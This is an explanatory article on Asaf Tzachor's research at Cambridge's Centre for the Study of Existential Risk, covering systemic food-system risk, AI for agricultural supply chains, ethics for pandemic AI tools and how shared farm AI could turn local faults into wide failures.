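# Asaf Tzachor's work on AI and systemic risk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

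## Where does Tzachor's work on food fit in CSER's study of systemic risk?

Asaf Tzachor is a sustainability scientist who studies how food systems fail and whether new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), makes them sturdier or more fragile. He did much of this work at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and is now at Reichman University in Israel. His Cambridge papers are part of research on systemic risk, the risk that a fault in one part of a connected system spreads and disables much of the whole. This usually happens through a cascading failure, in which one failure causes the next, within a system or across several.

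Martin Rees, then Astronomer Royal, founded CSER in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to CSER's *About us*, the centre works to reduce the risk of human extinction or civilisational collapse, and its researchers cover biology, the environment, AI and extreme technological risk. They mostly study global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm to human wellbeing on a global scale, including extinction. Food belongs on that agenda because many of the deaths in very different disasters, from an asteroid strike to a nuclear war, could come from hunger.

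### Tzachor and his co-authors

Tzachor came to CSER from environmental policy. According to his Reichman University staff profile, *Dr. Asaf Tzachor*, he studied environmental science at Oxford, earned a doctorate at University College London and headed strategy and sustainability at Israel's Ministry of Environmental Protection. He was acting dean of Reichman's School of Sustainability from 2023 to 2025, is now its vice dean, and still does research at CSER.

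By May 2021, Tzachor led two CSER projects, one on food security and global catastrophic risks and the other on AI for food supply chains. In an interview that month, CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), he described a world farming system that depends on a handful of staple crops, a limited set of exporting countries and the trade routes between them. He called the result a "progress trap", in which a growing population needs more intensive farming, which speeds up climate change and depletes the resources that farming needs. He expected intelligent machines to help, but also to have unintended consequences if people deployed them hastily. He had already given colleagues a talk on "AI for Global Food Security" before the pandemic, on 23 September 2019, according to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020).

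Two of his co-authors work mainly on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's founding executive director and its acting director from 2021 to 2023. He now runs a Cambridge programme on the global risks and governance of advanced AI, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Shahar Avin, a senior research associate at CSER, uses workshops and agent-based models (simulations of many interacting decision-makers) to design strategies for preventing catastrophes. He was also co-lead author of a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, according to the University of Cambridge's *Shahar Avin*.

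### Three parts of a catastrophe

Food's place in CSER's thinking comes from a scheme that Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already helped to write. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides every catastrophe scenario into three parts: a critical system that breaks, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either.

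They defined a critical system as any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. They arranged these systems in a hierarchy, with physical conditions such as a stable climate near the bottom, cells and bodies further up, and ecosystems and "sociotechnological" systems at the top. Food and health care are in that top group. Both depend on everything below them and keep the human population at its present size, so a long disruption to either could set off social unrest that does more harm than the original failure.

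A spread mechanism is the route by which a local failure becomes global. Some routes are natural, such as air and ocean currents, and others are human networks, such as airports, trade and the internet. Things that copy themselves, such as a virus, a computer worm or an ideology, can spread faster by using either kind of route. The failures of prevention range from individual short-sightedness to weak international monitoring. One of Avin and colleagues' examples is the Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

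Their worked example is a large asteroid. Mitigation fails because people lack the technology to deflect it. The impact raises a cloud of dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for long enough to undermine the global food system beyond people's ability to compensate.

A drought that ruins the harvest in one region damages the same critical system and may kill a great many people. Avin and colleagues nevertheless judged that a regional crop failure "would fall far short of posing a GCR" (global catastrophic risk). Farmers elsewhere still bring in a crop, and traders can move some of it to where people are hungry. To count as a global catastrophe, the failure would need something like the dust cloud to spread its effects to most of humanity.

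The scheme is useful for showing that different disasters can cause harm in the same way. Avin and colleagues mapped eight scenarios onto it and found that asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars all threaten to cut sunlight and starve people. A food supply that doesn't depend on normal sunlight would therefore help against all three, and they suggested that it might deserve more attention. Tzachor's work on "future foods" closely matches this need. In the 2021 interview he was most enthusiastic about algae, mealworms and mycoprotein (protein from fungi), which producers can grow in enclosed, modular units to guard against famine.

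They also counted digital networks among the spread mechanisms. They wrote that a cyberattack could cascade through health services, mines and power plants at the speed of digital communication. In a 2022 paper on AI in agriculture, Tzachor, Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two co-authors considered farms, which that example had not included.

The scheme sorts risks without weighing them. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that a measure that helps against many risks is not automatically the best use of money, because probability, cost and effectiveness also matter. They also left the third part, the failures of prevention, out of their mapping because it would have split each scenario into many finer ones. The missing probabilities soon became a point of dispute in the case of food.

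### The death spiral and its critics

In 2021 SJ Beard and six co-authors, including Avin and Tzachor, applied the scheme to climate change. They criticised studies of extreme warming for tracing a path from emissions to temperature to damage without explaining how the damage would add up to a global catastrophe. They proposed that this could happen through a feedback loop between collapsing social and ecological systems, which they called a "global systems death spiral".

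The loop they described links the living environment, the food system and world politics. Climate change and the loss of species reduce soil fertility and pollination. Warming also widens the range of crop pests and brings more extreme weather, which damages storage and transport as well as fields. Food shortages then contribute to conflict and state failure. Conflict is one of the larger drivers of species loss because it weakens environmental monitoring, government and property rights. The loop then repeats with a poorer environment and less capacity to repair it.

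Some links in this loop have stronger evidence than others. The authors reported mixed evidence on the link between climate and conflict. Extreme weather seems to matter more than slow climate trends, and small-scale violence responds more than large wars do. Their claim that a single climate effect could critically undermine the whole food system relied on Tzachor's earlier research, which they described as initial. They set out a possible pathway but did not estimate how likely it was.

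When the authors posted a preprint on an online discussion forum, one reader challenged its food argument. By this reader's figures, yields of almost all crops had risen by 200% since 1980 while the world warmed by about 0.8°C. Projected losses for major crops were typically no more than 20%, even at 5°C of warming, and yields were forecast to grow by a further 25% to 150% by 2050. The reader's objection does not depend on the exact numbers, since even half the past growth would far exceed the projected loss. The reader also doubted the slower stresses on the authors' list, citing phosphate reserves that would last 300 to 400 years and soil erosion that would reduce potential yield by around 10% by 2050. Another commenter, who had researched the question for German policymakers, agreed that global supply looked safe and expected famines to come from unequal access, but worried about civil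 strife, migration and other indirect effects.

One author replied that the paper was about the food supply's vulnerability to rapid, global disruption, and that the catastrophe consists of both the shock and how it cascades through connected systems. The author promised to ask the team's food expert, presumably Tzachor, about the probability. The second commenter answered that everyone agreed about cascades, but that the paper still overstated the direct risk to food.

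The two sides were partly talking about different quantities. A yield trend describes average supply over decades, while the cascade argument is about a bad year in which several things fail together. High average yields do not rule out such a year, particularly if farmers achieved them by concentrating on a few crops. But the reply also makes a concession, because if the shock is the main cause, soil erosion and phosphorus depletion matter only to the extent that they make shocks more likely or harder to absorb, and the authors did not show how much they do. The critics had the stronger case on the direct effect of climate change on global food supply. The question of cascades stayed open because nobody had quantified them.

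### The grant behind the research

The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported both the 2018 classification and the larger programme that followed. According to the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*, the programme ran from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022 with an award of $1,606,435 and Rees as director. Its researchers were to build tools for forecasting global risks and modelling the connections between them, develop practical policy proposals, and build a wider community of people in government, industry and civil society who would use the results.

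The foundation lists three publications under the grant, and Tzachor co-wrote two of them: the climate paper with the death spiral and the 2022 paper on farm AI. CSER lists more of his work under the same programme. One paper is about large language models as a source of advice for farmers, and another is about how AI could help people expand safely into space. A third is about using digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a physical system, for the United Nations' development goals. The list also includes a feasibility study of growing spirulina, an edible microalga, on a large scale in Iceland, and an expert survey, with more than fifty authors, on how trouble in the food system could lead to civil unrest in the United Kingdom.

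These papers are only loosely related. The survey on unrest is the closest to systemic risk in the strict sense, since it covers how a failure in one system spreads to another. The Icelandic study is about a remedy, and the paper on space has little to do with food. The funding also paid for a whole team, so these lists do not show that food was at the centre of the programme.

The grant did bring Tzachor collaborators. CSER hired three people for the programme in early 2020, and two of them, the volcano specialist Lara Mani and the engineer Catherine Richards, later wrote papers with him. In 2021, he, Mani and a third author argued that moderate volcanic eruptions could cause a global catastrophe because so much critical infrastructure clusters near active volcanoes. CSER's *Global systemic risk* lists this idea of infrastructure "pinch points" among the centre's early contributions to the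 field, along with its mapping of the pathways from climate change to catastrophe, which Tzachor also worked on.

### From 2022 to the present

In CSER's view, researchers studying catastrophic risk had made only limited use of ideas about systemic risk, and those studying systemic risk rarely considered the worst cases. CSER researchers now work with the United Nations and the G20 to close that gap. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the theory. Its twelve authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh but not Tzachor or Avin.

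Arnscheidt and colleagues objected to treating a risk as the same thing as a hazard, as in "the risk of an asteroid impact", because risk also depends on how human society responds. They separated vulnerability, which is a property of the system before anything happens, from amplification, the process by which the eventual damage outgrows the initial shock. Connections between countries make small shocks easier to survive, because one region can cover another's shortfall, but they make large shocks worse, because failures can spread. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

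Food is one of the paper's main examples. Production depends increasingly on a few grain species, companies and countries, which raises output in normal times but leaves fewer alternatives when conditions change. Governments can make a price shock worse by restricting trade, which usually pushes prices up further. Arnscheidt and colleagues cited Tzachor's volcano paper in discussing amplification, his work on future foods as an example of splitting a critical system into modules, and his 2022 farm AI paper to support the claim that AI will deepen agriculture's dependence on technology. By 2025, then, the centre was using work on food as cases for its general theory.

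Tzachor's own recent contribution to the subject is a paper on the worst food shocks. Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, defined such a failure as a shortage that overwhelms the response capacities of governments and private companies. It would arrive quickly, last for several years and affect global food supply by 5–10% or more. The triggers they considered include:

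- a sudden loss of sunlight after an eruption, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact;
- extreme weather that hits several major growing regions at once and cuts yields by more than 10%;
- a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north, which could eliminate half the area suitable for wheat and maize;
- a breakdown in trade and in supplies of fertiliser, fuel and machinery, which could reduce crop production by up to 40%.

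This partly answers the critics of 2021, because the definition has a threshold and most of the triggers are abrupt events that rising yields would do little to prevent. Wescombe and colleagues also reported forecasts of a more than 10% chance this century for each of a large climate-changing eruption, a nuclear war and a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. The probability of mass famine must be lower than that of the triggers, because a nuclear war might be too small to dim the sun and a food system might cope. The threshold is also fairly low. Arnscheidt and colleagues used the death of a tenth of humanity as their benchmark for a global catastrophe, and a 5% fall in food supply might kill far fewer people than that.

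AI is only a small part of the paper. Wescombe and colleagues named it once in a plain-language summary, listing it as a possible cause alongside war, volcanoes and pandemics, but none of the triggers in their abstract is an AI failure.

The rest of Tzachor's recent output shows the same shift. Reichman University lists twenty of his journal papers from 2024 to 2026, and only two have AI in the title. One deals with electronic waste from generative AI, the other with research that combines AI and industrial ecology (the study of material flows through the economy). Neither title suggests a study of AI failing inside a critical system. Nine of the twenty concern raw materials, batteries or the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five concern food and farming, three of them spirulina. Of the eighteen journal papers listed for 2020 to 2023, six name AI or language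 models in the title. The university presents the list as a selection, and counting titles is a crude method, but neither easily explains a fall from a third to a tenth. Some of the newer papers on minerals return to his 2021 concern with how exposed a country or an industry is when its supplies are at risk.

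## Can AI help in a crisis without adding new dangers?

In 2020 Tzachor published two works that treat AI mainly as a way to manage crises. One is a report on where AI could protect the supply of staple crops, which CSER classifies as part of a critical system. The other is a short comment, written with three co-authors, on using AI against COVID-19 without skipping ethical review.

### Where AI could protect the food supply

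In *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Supply Chain Risk Management*, Tzachor (2020) asked which parts of the food supply chain most need protection and which could most easily adopt AI. CGIAR, a global partnership of agricultural research institutes, published two versions of the report, dated February and June 2020, and both use the same survey.

Tzachor first interviewed five specialists for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two worked at Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing, one at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and one at CGIAR. The fifth had worked for the World Bank and the World Food Programme. They helped him cut a draft model of the supply chain from 14 phases to eight: seed production, farming, local storage and transport, trade, long-distance transport and storage, processing, retail, and consumption and waste. The model covers wheat, maize, rice and soybean, which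 occupy about half the world's cropland.

He then surveyed 72 CGIAR researchers. They scored each phase from 1 to 100 for how vulnerable it would be over the next ten years, and again for how receptive it would be to AI. They gave separate scores for the United States and Canada and for a group of seven developing countries (China, India, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Vietnam, Brazil and Argentina). He asked them to consider eight kinds of risk, including pests, extreme weather, broken infrastructure, price swings and political instability, but not faults in the AI itself.

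Tzachor singled out three phases as especially vulnerable:

| Phase | Vulnerability, US and Canada | Vulnerability, developing group | Receptiveness to AI, developing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 64.15 | 75.75 | 21–40 band |
| Local storage and transport | 52.06 | 69.29 | 21–40 band |
| Long-distance transport and storage | 47.69 | 51.58 | 49.2 |
| Average of all eight phases | 37.87 | 49.8 | 37.39 |

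The two vulnerability averages in the bottom row appear only in the February version. Both versions include the average scores for receptiveness to AI, which were 63.26 in the US and Canada and 37.39 in the developing group.

Tzachor found that respondents expected every phase except seed production in North America to become more vulnerable over the decade. His other main conclusion was that AI looked hardest to introduce in the highly vulnerable phases in developing countries, where people needed it most.

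The survey does not really support the first conclusion. Respondents rated how vulnerable each phase would be but not how vulnerable it already was, so their answers cannot show an increase. Tzachor seems to have counted any average above the lowest band, "not at all vulnerable", as an increase. North American seed production, which scored 14.19 in the February version, was the only phase in that band.

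The second conclusion is better supported, though the gap is mostly between regions. In North America, farming scored high on both vulnerability and receptiveness to AI (70.05), so need and feasibility coincided there. Tzachor suggested that developing countries scored lower on receptiveness because they had less digital infrastructure, but he called this a guess because he hadn't asked respondents for their reasons. The questionnaire also included an instruction to consider digital infrastructure before scoring, which probably pushed their answers in that direction.

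All 72 respondents worked for one organisation and belonged to its big-data networks, and 51 of them attended the same convention in India in 2019. In his June version, Tzachor argued that the sample avoided "knowledge biases" because most CGIAR centres are in developing regions. Their location is a reason to trust the scores for developing countries, but it makes the scores for North America less reliable. The standard errors are only about two points, but they don't account for a bias that most of the respondents share. The respondents also had to give China and Bangladesh a single score. Tzachor acknowledged that his two regions were too broad to design local measures from, and he recommended studying one risk, one use of AI and one country at a time.

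The survey also did not cover whether AI would reduce any of these risks. Tzachor still concluded from it in the February version that AI had "significant potential" to do so, but he dropped that sentence from the June summary. The report is therefore best read as a record of where specialists in 2019 thought AI could be introduced. They were thinking of sensors, broadband and robots, which require much more equipment than a farmer needs to ask a chatbot for advice on a phone.

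### The case for ethics with urgency

Rushing AI into the weakest places once a crisis begins would be one response to the gap Tzachor described, and his second work of 2020 is about the dangers of such haste. In *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency*, Tzachor, Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that AI tools could help save lives in the pandemic, but that deploying them rapidly raised hard ethical problems. They proposed "ethics with urgency", meaning that ethical review should move as fast as deployment. CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020) lists three minimum requirements: rapid foresight to anticipate risks, checks that systems behave as intended, and continuing independent oversight.

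Two of the four authors explained the danger of haste more fully in *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* (Cave, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021), published in the BMJ, a medical journal. They pointed out that speed leaves less time for testing, while wide deployment multiplies the harm from whatever the testers missed. Developers also have little data on a new disease, and the data may not represent the people doctors will use the tool on. Waiting has drawbacks too, because some tools, such as forecasting models, are most useful to governments in the first weeks of an outbreak, when data are scarcest.

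To avoid new dangers, Jess Whittlestone preferred to do much of the work before a crisis. Heaven (2020), in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, interviewed her for MIT Technology Review in the week the comment came out. She wanted "ethics by design", in which engineers learn to think through a system's consequences while they build it. She also wanted people with technical expertise involved at every level, because the officials who decide how to use AI don't always understand how it can go wrong. She said a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients come first needs an ethical framework in place beforehand.

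### A cough test in three steps

Smartphone apps designed to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough are a good test case for the three requirements. They were meant to give anyone with a phone an instant result. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers reporting that audio could reveal an infection, 44 of them with performance scores above 0.90. They then tested this claim as part of the UK government's pandemic response.

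Rapid foresight would start with who might be harmed. Cave and colleagues noted that only about 41.5% of people worldwide had a smartphone in 2019, which limits both whose coughs developers can learn from and who can use the app. Wrong results do harm as well. A false alarm sends a healthy person into isolation, and a false all-clear may encourage an infected person to see more people. Coppock and colleagues put these effects into a formula, which can be rearranged as follows:

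Benefit per test = p × [s × (R − c) − (1 − s) × d] − (1 − p) × f × c

Here p is the share of users who are infected, s is the share of infected users the app flags, and f is the share of healthy users it wrongly flags. R is the number of infections that isolating one infected person prevents, d is the number of extra infections that a false all-clear causes, and c is the harm of isolating one person, also measured in infections.

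In a hypothetical group of 1,000 app users, 20 are infected. The app catches 12 of them and wrongly flags 196 of the 980 healthy users. This example sets R at 1 and d at 0.25, two of the values Coppock and colleagues used. If isolation does little harm (c = 0.02), the app does about as much good as preventing six infections. If isolation is ten times as harmful, the app does as much harm as causing 32 infections. This part of foresight can be fast, since the calculation takes minutes. It takes longer to agree on how bad it is to isolate a healthy person, which is a value judgement that the people affected should have a say in.

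Checking that the app behaves as intended took much longer. Coppock and colleagues collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 were infected. They scored classifiers by the probability of ranking a random infected person above a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best classifier first scored 0.846. But most of the volunteers had taken a test because they had symptoms, which tied symptoms to infection far more closely than in the general population. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people of the same age, gender and symptoms, the score fell to 0.619. The classifier had mostly picked up symptoms that people could have reported themselves.

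They also simulated a more typical population, in which a model using reported symptoms and basic personal details scored 0.757. Adding audio recordings raised the score slightly, to 0.787, while audio alone scored 0.733.

This check was thorough but slow. Recruitment ran from March 2021 to March 2022, and the results came out in December 2022. Developers could have run a cruder check much earlier by comparing their app with a symptom questionnaire on the same people.

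Independent oversight would need to continue after a tool is released, because its usefulness can change. In the simulations, every classifier became less useful as the share of uninfected people with symptoms rose from 10% to 30%, which could happen in an ordinary cold season. Overseers would also need access to the tools. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021), some hospitals signed nondisclosure agreements with AI vendors, and some doctors told the epidemiologist Laure Wynants that they weren't allowed to name the software they used.

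### Does review bring useful tools sooner?

The comment's boldest claim is that review could speed up the benefits of AI by strengthening public trust. This is most plausible for tools that people choose whether to use. A contact-tracing app does little if people refuse to install it. In Britain, legal and security experts objected to a plan to collect the app's data centrally, and the government chose a decentralised design. Trust can also collapse after a mistake. The University of Cambridge cited the December 2020 protests at Stanford's medical centre, where an algorithm had put staff working from home ahead of staff on COVID-19 wards for vaccination. Both cases show that distrust does harm, but neither shows that a reviewed tool reached people sooner than it would have without review.

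Hospital software does not need the public to install anything, but its main problem in the pandemic was that it did not work. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) examined 66 models, rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, and recommended none for use. By mid-2021 their review covered 232 models, and they thought two were promising enough for further testing. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a second team, which included Derek Driggs of Cambridge, reviewed models for reading chest scans. They narrowed 2,212 studies to 61 and found no model of potential clinical use.

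Many of the errors were basic. Many teams unknowingly used scans of children as their examples of patients without COVID-19, so their models learned to tell children from adults. Other models used the fonts on hospitals' scan labels as a clue, because some fonts came from hospitals with sicker patients. MIT Technology Review reported that hospitals had nevertheless used a few of the algorithms the two review teams examined.

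An honest review would have delayed or stopped most of these tools, whatever the public thought of them, but it might still have brought a good one sooner. Wynants told the magazine that clinics might already have had something useful if the teams building near-identical models had tested existing ones. The chance of getting a useful tool sooner seems a stronger argument for early review than public trust, because it doesn't depend on patients knowing that a review took place.

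Participants in workshops at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, credited much of the success of pandemic data analysis to "permissive" regulation, according to a report quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That counts against the idea that more oversight always helps. But a government can make data easier to share and still require testing of the resulting tool.

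The pandemic also offered few successes to judge by. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Reflecting on the use of AI and data-driven technology in the pandemic* (2021) concluded that conventional data analysis, rather than AI, had been central to the response. In June 2020, Whittlestone had similarly told Heaven that AI was probably never going to play a huge role. This evidence concerns narrow models from the first years of the pandemic and is a poor guide to how today's far more capable systems would perform in an emergency.

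### Who could stop a bad tool?

A review that has to keep pace with deployment may become a formality. Heaven raised a similar worry with Whittlestone, remarking that ethics boards tend to be toothless. She shared the frustration but thought the crisis was making people see the need for practical solutions. Her hope rested on changing attitudes, and she offered no way to enforce compliance.

Some AI ethics boards have worked better than others. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett credits DeepMind's internal review committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, and counts Google's external advisory council among the failures.

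The work of Wynants and colleagues is the best evidence that a fast review can have substance. They searched the literature on 13 and 24 March 2020 and published their first findings on 7 April, more than two months before the comment appeared. They found serious faults in the models and advised against using any of them. The review was quick enough, but they had no authority over developers or hospitals, and researchers went on producing models with the same faults.

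Cave and colleagues partly addressed this. They organised the ethical questions around four established principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. For example, a system that ranks patients only by their risk of death may do harm by ignoring long COVID. They wanted governments to decide in advance whom to consult in a health crisis and how, so that the public could hold officials to that process and to a published explanation of their decisions. They rejected a checklist that officials could follow mechanically.

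Rules set in advance are harder to cut short under pressure, so this is a better answer than Whittlestone's in the interview. It still leaves the final decision with politicians and public health officials, who may be under the most pressure to act. The BMJ paper does not propose giving an independent body the power to block or withdraw a tool.

Researchers were still asking for this kind of preparation five years after the comment. Ndembi, Rammer and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response*, argued for an ethical framework and guidelines. *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics* (2025) recommended more research on how AI performs in public health and suggested keeping immature tools out of the field.

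## How could AI on farms turn a local fault into a wide failure?

A faulty COVID-19 tool could harm patients at the hospitals that used it. In February 2022 Tzachor and four co-authors described how many users of AI in farming could fail together, even with no emergency to rush them into using it. Their paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is a perspective article, which makes an argument and reports no new data. Two of the co-authors, Medha Devare and Brian King, worked at CGIAR, and the others were Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The five state that they developed the paper jointly and contributed equally to the writing.

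Tzachor and his co-authors sorted the risks into three kinds: poor data, narrow design goals combined with unequal adoption, and deployment at scale. Systemic risk arises mainly from deployment at scale, but many of the errors that could spread would start in the data or design.

### Where the errors start

Research institutes hold a great deal of farm data, but often in incompatible formats. For decades they have also studied wheat, rice and maize far more than crops such as cassava, sorghum and quinoa, which matter most to the poorest farmers. Their datasets rarely cover Indigenous practices such as growing crops among trees. Decision support software, which advises farmers on matters such as when to irrigate, fertilise or spray, may therefore serve these farmers badly. Tzachor and his co-authors feared that farmers would stop trusting digital advice and that food security would eventually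 suffer, but gave no example of this happening.

In *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (2021), Galaz, Centeno and colleagues described a more direct route to harm, in which a model that works on a large farm with plentiful data can give damaging advice when someone transfers it to a small farm elsewhere.

A model can also cause harm when it works as designed. In an example that the University of Cambridge publicised, a system optimised only for short-term yield leads to enough fertiliser use to pollute the soil and nearby waterways. A model can leave out social harms in the same way. More than 98 million children work in farming, fishing, forestry and livestock, and software that doesn't account for who does the work may help to keep them in those jobs.

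Not everyone would share the gains. Small-scale farmers run about 475 million of the world's roughly 570 million farms, and many have poor internet access. Those who do adopt the technology may become tied to proprietary systems that they don't fully understand.

These harms could be serious, but most either affect particular groups of farmers or build up slowly. A sudden, wide failure requires the same mistake on many farms in the same season.

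### From one farm to many

Tzachor and his co-authors expected large commercial farms, which have the money to buy AI first, to rely on a small number of platforms. Each platform could then become a single point of failure, a shared component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it.

A model might overestimate how much nitrogen a crop needs. On one farm, this wastes money and damages the soil. But in a monoculture, where farmers grow a single variety over a large area, the same algorithms may irrigate, fertilise and inspect all the fields. The crop responds in the same way everywhere, and the software meant to detect the damage may share the fault that caused it. The authors warned that over-fertilisation and damage to soil microbes could then lead to large-scale crop failures.

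They also listed poorly calibrated sensors as a cause. One bad sensor harms one farm, so a wide failure would need something like a manufacturing fault in a whole batch or an error in shared calibration software.

An attacker could produce a similar result on purpose. Tzachor and his co-authors mentioned ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays), attacks that overload a service, and interference with self-driving tractors, sprayers and harvesters. An attacker could also corrupt the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. If many farms use that model, one successful attack could affect them all.

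A simple calculation, not from the paper, shows how sharing one system changes the risk. Suppose each of 1,000 farms has a 1% chance of failing in any year. On average, 10 farms fail each year, whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared system. If the failures are independent, between 4 and 16 farms fail in about 96% of years, and the chance of losing all 1,000 at once is effectively zero. If they all come from the shared system, no farms fail in most years, but there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together.

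The shared system might well be safer than the separate ones, because its maker can afford better engineers. If the yearly chance of failure drops to 0.1%, the average loss falls from ten farms to one, but there is still a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all 1,000 farms at once. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with ladders tied together. Dividing the farms equally among ten independent systems, each with the original 1% chance of failure, makes a total loss almost impossible, but leaves a roughly 10% chance each year that at least one group of 100 fails.

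The authors' last mechanism is speed. When machines react to one another faster than people can intervene, small errors can cascade, as in a stock market "flash crash". This seems less likely in a field, where crops grow over months and a farmer has time to notice a fault. Some mistakes are still hard to undo, since fertiliser and pesticide can't be recovered once a machine has spread them. *Managing the risks of artificial intelligence in agriculture* (Sparrow, Howard and Degeling, 2021) instead describes the risk of a flash crash in financial markets, where trading algorithms could distort the price and short-term availability of staple foods. The comparison fits better there, although share prices recovered after the 2010 crash the paper cites.

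### What do farms really share?

TensorFlow and PyTorch, the platforms the authors named, are weak examples of how a fault could spread, because sharing a software library links products much less closely than sharing a running service. Both are free libraries that developers use to build and run AI models. Two companies can use PyTorch to train different models on different data, and a mistake in one company's fertiliser advice would not appear in the other's. There is also no central PyTorch service whose breakdown would stop tractors, because each product runs its own copy. A security flaw in the library or a malicious update could expose many products at once, but companies install updates at different times.

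Farms rarely have enough computing power to analyse their own sensor data, so, as Galaz and colleagues explained, the data often go to cloud services for storage and analysis. A breakdown there could cut off many farms at once. The harm would depend on the task, because a farmer can wait a day for a yield forecast more easily than for instructions to a machine in the middle of spraying.

Manufacturers' software could also spread a fault. In July 2025 John Deere (2025) launched a digital service that lets owners install software when they replace a machine's electronic controllers. The service gives farmers more freedom to do their own repairs, but it also shows how one company's software reaches many machines, and a faulty version could reach them the same way.

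The best evidence of an actual dependency linking farms concerns satellite positioning. In April 2023 Inmarsat's I-4 F1 communications satellite failed over East Asia and the Pacific. According to FarmPoint's *Questions raised about reliance of satellite technology for farming* (2023), some Australian farmers lost the precise positioning they used for sowing, fertilising and spraying, and had to go back to older methods. An article carried by RNA News reported that the outage lasted 12 hours and that the satellite supported machinery from John Deere, Case, Trimble and Ag Leader. If so, a farmer who bought from several of these manufacturers to spread the risk would still have depended on one satellite.

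A larger test came on 10 May 2024, when the strongest solar storm in two decades disturbed the upper atmosphere and distorted satellite signals over the American Midwest. According to Space.com's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025), positioning errors reached 70 metres in central states. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, but some regions had problems for up to two days. Many farmers were planting maize at the time, and rain had already put several states behind schedule.

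Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, used a model to estimate that the delay reduced the maize harvest in 12 states by between 17.4 million and 424 million bushels, worth $69.6 million to $1.7 billion. The range is wide because the researchers had to assume how many farms depended on satellite guidance, how fast their planters worked and how much each delay reduced yield. Even the top figure is only a little over 2% of the value of the 2023 US maize crop ($73.9 billion).

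The storm supports the general point that Tzachor and his co-authors make about dependence, although it was not an AI failure and farmers can use satellite guidance without machine learning. In 2010, Griffin had estimated that losing satellite positioning for a whole season would cost Midwestern farms $500 million. The upper estimate for this one short storm is more than three times that. Griffin and colleagues explained that farmers often cannot return to the old method when the technology is switched off, because they have bought wider planters and given up the physical markers that once kept their rows straight.

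Some receivers held up better in the storm because they use several satellite systems, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Manage Effects of Solar Storms* (2024). This variety offers limited protection, since all the signals pass through the same disturbed atmosphere. The magazine estimated that a season without any precision technology could reduce yields by 15–30%, but considered a solar storm highly unlikely to cause such a season.

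### Attacks on food companies

The 2022 paper cited two cyberattacks from 2021 as evidence that such attacks already threatened food. One hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor, and affected its plants in Australia and North America. The other, a ransomware attack, hit NEW Cooperative, an American business that supplies feed grain for 11 million farm animals. Both were attacks on company computers, not on AI that runs a farm. They are good evidence that a few large firms have become points of failure in the food supply, whether or not farmers use AI. The paper presented the JBS attack only as an early sign of what digital technology might bring.

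Such attacks have become more common. According to ThreatBeat's *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* (2026), an industry group that shares threat information counted 265 ransomware attacks on food and agriculture in 2025, up from 206 in 2024. The Record (2025) reported that one of them cost South Africa's largest chicken producer more than $1 million.

These numbers don't show that farm AI has made the sector more vulnerable. The industry group attributed the attacks to the volume of indiscriminate ransomware, and food accounted for only 4.2% of the attacks it tracked across critical sectors. The attacks also hit hundreds of separate companies at different times, which is closer to the independent case in the calculation above. The shared case would look more like the scenario Sparrow and colleagues imagined, in which one software exploit cuts a whole country's harvest by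 making autonomous tractors plant seed too deep or disabling them when farmers need them most.

### Would this be a global catastrophe?

The argument can be read as fitting the three-part scheme that Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write in 2018, although the 2022 paper does not cite that scheme. Food is the critical system. The spread mechanism is whatever the farms share, such as a model, a cloud service or a satellite. Prevention fails if companies release systems without testing them for shared faults and no authority checks for those faults. The paper calls agriculture "a safety-critical system of high consequence for human development", but it does not argue that farm AI threatens a global catastrophe.

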